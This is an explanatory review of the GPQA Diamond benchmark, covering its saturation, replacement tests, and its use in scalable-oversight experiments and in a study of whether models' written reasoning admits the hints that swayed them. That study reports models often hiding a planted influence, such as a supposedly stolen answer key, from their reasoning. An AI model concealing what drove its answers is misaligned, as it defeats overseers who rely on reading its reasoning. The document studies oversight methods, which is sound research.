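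Independent model-testing companies reached the same view of Diamond. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had archived the test as saturated. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, describing it as "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations".

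The total scores support that decision for the best models. On Vals AI's leaderboard, a conventional significance test finds no significant difference between first place and any of the next 23 entries, down to GPT-5.6 Terra at 90.91%. That group includes Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna, although Fable's listed output price is about 40 times Luna's. Their Diamond scores would be almost no help in choosing between those two. Comparing models question by question would separate some pairs, but not those that differ by two or three questions.

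The science tests that replaced Diamond are much further from saturation. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that models carry out at a computer's command line, with 63%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% and GPT-6.1 Sol 58%. But with so few tasks, the standard error of the difference between 63% and 58% is about eight points, so these scores don't reliably rank the top three either. The index's other science test has only 40 physics questions, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on it, 72% to 61%, is also unreliable. By contrast, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the general-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, and with that many questions a four-point lead is nearly two standard errors.

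Diamond can still distinguish between weaker models. Scores for the 138 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard range from 27.02% to 95.45%, and some of the spread is among recent small models. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 88.89% and GPT-5.4 Nano 77.53%, a difference of about three standard errors. Newer tests can be too hard to tell such models apart. On Terminal-Bench-Science, most of the models with downloadable weights that Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10%. A developer of small models could reasonably keep using Diamond for now, though cheap models are approaching the maximum score too. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest on the Vals AI leaderboard, already scores 91.67%.

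Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, concludes that Diamond still separated models while the coding test SWE-bench Verified was becoming less able to. In data up to March 2026, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 1.3 points of one another on that test but were spread over 9.1 points on Diamond. However, Amin picked these models for their coding, so some were well behind the leaders in science, and most of the scores came from the developers. The comparison shows that in March Diamond could still distinguish good coding models with different scientific abilities, but not that it could rank the best models in science, then or now.

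Transcripts from a saturated test may also contain information that the scores leave out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compared pairs of transcripts, the written records of how two models had solved a question. The researchers used only questions that the strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and only transcripts that ended in the right answer. They used these comparisons to predict how models would do on harder questions. Across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the squared error of the predictions was about a fifth of the squared error from assuming that every model had the average ability of earlier ones.

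Diamond was one of three benchmarks in the science group, so the result is not specific to it. The method also needs the models' reasoning, which many developers of closed models don't release in full. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the science transcripts, the error rose from 0.27 to 0.94. The predictions also weren't reliable in every period. Comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, when a developer or regulator would most have wanted a warning.

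## Whether GPQA still serves research on supervising stronger models

Researchers have published few oversight experiments on GPQA. In 2024, *Safetywashing* described GPQA and the QuALITY reading questions as the two datasets commonly used for this work, but the debate experiments of that period relied mainly on QuALITY. The largest experiment on GPQA used language models as judges. Only one study appears to have put Diamond questions to human judges working with an AI system, and its human scores are unreliable.

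### Weaker models as judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used GPQA as one of nine tasks in their study. They drew 128 questions for each task and reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a wrong one picked at random, so a guessing judge would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments. The judges were three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B) and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

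The baseline was the judge's accuracy when it answered alone. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argued for one answer and the judge could question it. The researchers ran each question twice, assigning the consultant the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds before the judge chose.

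GPQA appeared in two versions. In the plain version, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any gap between them was one of ability. In the other, as in the earlier story experiments, the debaters had information hidden from the judge, in this case an expert's explanation of the correct answer. They could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

Kenton and colleagues combined the plain version's results with those from four other tasks without hidden information, on general knowledge, school mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1) and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less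 accurate. The researchers put most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself.

These pooled tests provide little evidence about GPQA on its own. For a judge who gets 60% right, the standard error on 128 questions is 4.3 points, so a modest benefit from debate could easily go undetected. Pooling all five tasks reduces the standard error to 1.9 points.

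The researchers also had the model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 84% of the time on the five tasks. Judges who heard from a single consultant were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more right ones. This comparison is probably the more important one for training, since rewarding a model for wrong answers it would have chosen itself teaches it to repeat them.

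Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, used GPQA to imitate specialists who can't answer a question but can rule out an option, as a cardiologist might rule out heart disease. Suppose the specialist rejects one of the three wrong options at random. A model with the right answer always avoids the rejected option, and a model with a wrong answer avoids it two times in three. If A is the model's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoids the rejected option, then

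q = A + (2/3)(1 − A), which gives A = 3q − 2

This lets researchers estimate a model's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers, but the estimate is noisy. At 60% accuracy, about 4.3 rejections provide as much information as one correct answer. With 120 rejections per run, Yin and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano averaged 59.2%, compared with 59.5% on the full dataset. But a single run's estimate had a standard deviation of about nine points, so the close match was partly luck.

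The researchers generated the rejections from the answer key, so no specialists took part. GPQA may also be a poor fit for real specialists. When the four options are different values of the same quantity, a physicist who can rule one out has often done most of the calculation already.

### Experiments with people

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used human judges, recruiting more than 420 people online to answer questions from nine datasets, including 146 from Diamond. On the 88 Diamond questions in the test set, individuals scored 38.3%, a majority vote of participants scored 44.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 68.2%. The human scores are hard to trust because the interface always listed the correct option first, although the gap between them and the model's score looks suitable for an oversight experiment.

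For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers also tried showing participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Across all the datasets in this part of the study, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain small enough to be chance. The participants had mostly learned to accept good suggestions, but an overseer also needs to catch bad ones. Only about 15 of the 191 questions came from Diamond, too few to show whether the help worked there.

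Other recent studies with human judges used different questions. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology and had Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

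Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a setting closer to ordinary supervision, in which the model gave its own answers and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Neither of the two simple oversight methods tested improved accuracy overall. However, having participants first read the model's arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants who checked the answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

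### What a 96% score leaves for an overseer to add

The best models now answer 96% of the Diamond questions correctly, so a judge who accepts every answer from such a model without reading the question also scores 96%. An oversight method can improve on that judge by at most four points, or about eight questions. This limit on what an oversight experiment could show is an inference from the scores, not an experimental finding.

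For its improvement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a method would have to correct at least six of the eight errors without spoiling any right answers. A judge that wrongly overturned 5% of the right answers would lower the score by 4.8 points, more than it could gain by correcting every error. By comparison, accepting every answer from GPT-4 in 2023 would have left 61 points to gain.

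Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a similar example they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that, because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat any oversight method that relies on a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight.

People may already behave somewhat like this. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in which Bowman and colleagues had paired non-experts with a chat model. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This would fit a simple strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the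 person is bad at judging the model's arguments. But the pattern could also arise because participants talked longer about harder questions.

Researchers can give the judge errors to detect by assigning the model a wrong answer to argue for on half the questions. A judge who always trusts the model then scores 50%, however capable the model is, and can again gain up to 50 points by telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate with assigned sides has the same effect, since the judge hears a case for both answers.

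Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also propose replacing the judge's accuracy with a measure of how much a method favours honesty:

ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a model argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives a wrong answer after a model argues for that. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the result is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so OpenTrust scores zero regardless of how often the model is right.

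However, assigned answers test only whether judges can reject a false case that a model made on request, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this in consultancy, where judges did worse against wrong answers that the model would have chosen itself than against wrong answers in general. The researchers attribute this to models making their own mistakes on harder questions. They also note that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may make them poor advocates for a false answer. A method could therefore do well with assigned answers and still miss most of the eight real errors.

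### Whether the gap between judges and models is still useful

High scores have also made GPQA better suited to its purpose in one way, because the best models now lead its original non-experts by about 60 points, up from five for GPT-4, although the newer scores are for Diamond only. A debate on Diamond questions, with assigned sides, judges from outside the field and no hidden text, would be closer to supervising a superior system than any experiment possible when GPQA appeared. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

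The effect of errors in the answer key depends on the experiment's design. If about seven answers in the key are wrong, they would affect roughly 3.5% of judgments in debates where the debaters are assigned sides, which is tolerable when judges are scoring 60% or 70%. But if a model that scores 96% chooses its own answers, those seven questions could account for nearly all of its apparent errors. Judges would then score higher by overruling the model when it was right.

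Finding suitable model judges has become harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments on programming and logic puzzles in which a critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This is a plausible rule, but five pairings are too few to establish it. On Diamond, even some cheap models now score above 90%, which leaves a critic little to contribute when they are the judges. A judge trained on the published answers would not need a critic's help either.

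Carro and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem. Two of their model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, got about 85% of the claims right before any debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Small models are still an option as judges. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has seven billion parameters, scored 49.2% on Diamond in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). But Kenton and colleagues' smallest judge did worse with debate than without it, so a judge that needs help must still be capable enough to use it.

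Human judges are less likely to know the answers, but online participants can now paste the questions into a chatbot. A new study would therefore need to supervise its participants or restrict their web access.

Some researchers have looked for questions outside GPQA. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found most of them "either saturated or noisily labeled". They chose programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a program can check each answer.

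### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Young used Diamond for a different kind of safety research, in which high scores and wrong answer keys matter much less. A supervisor might hope to spot trouble by reading a model's written reasoning, but that works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

Young gave 12 models with downloadable weights all 198 Diamond questions and 300 questions from MMLU, a broader exam-style benchmark. Each model first answered normally, then answered again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the suggested option, Young counted it as influenced and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model had acknowledged in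 its reasoning that it relied on the hint.

Across both question sets, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models admitted using the supposedly stolen key 79.4% of the time, but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. A cruder keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would usually miss the hint.

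The exact rates depend heavily on the grading method. A second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is also far above the 39% from an earlier study, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit.

Some of the answers that Young counted as influenced may have changed by chance. A sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and models switched to it in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs. Models switched 650 times when given the hint about an earlier conversation. If about 186 of those switches were random, with no influence to acknowledge, the true acknowledgement rate for that hint would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

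Young points out that errors in the answer key don't affect this measure, because it records whether the model acknowledged the hint, not whether its answer was right. The test can also work on models with high accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.0% on Diamond, yet hints swayed it more often than any other model, in 44.6% of cases on average.

Testing whether a model's explanation mentions an influence on its answer is different from helping a person judge that answer. Young planted the influence and so knew what an honest explanation should mention, but a supervisor usually doesn't know what to look for. A model can also describe its reasoning faithfully and still be wrong about the chemistry. Young didn't test whether people who read the reasoning could spot wrong answers.

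### Rein's turn to task length

In the AXRP interview, recorded in late September 2025, Rein called GPQA "mostly saturated or pretty close to it". Rein still considered how hard tasks are for people an important measure of AI systems, but said that it misses much of what people can do and AI systems can't. By then, models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet they often failed at everyday jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight.

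This was part of the reasoning behind Rein's later work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities and risks. METR times people with relevant experience on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPQA's questions are hard because they require rare expertise. METR tries to remove the effect of expertise by timing people who already have it, hoping to better measure a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions. Time also provides a common scale for very different tasks, so researchers can follow progress after any one benchmark saturates. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, Rein counted GPQA among the traditional benchmarks that lack this advantage. But the new measure still tracks capability and doesn't test whether people can supervise the models.
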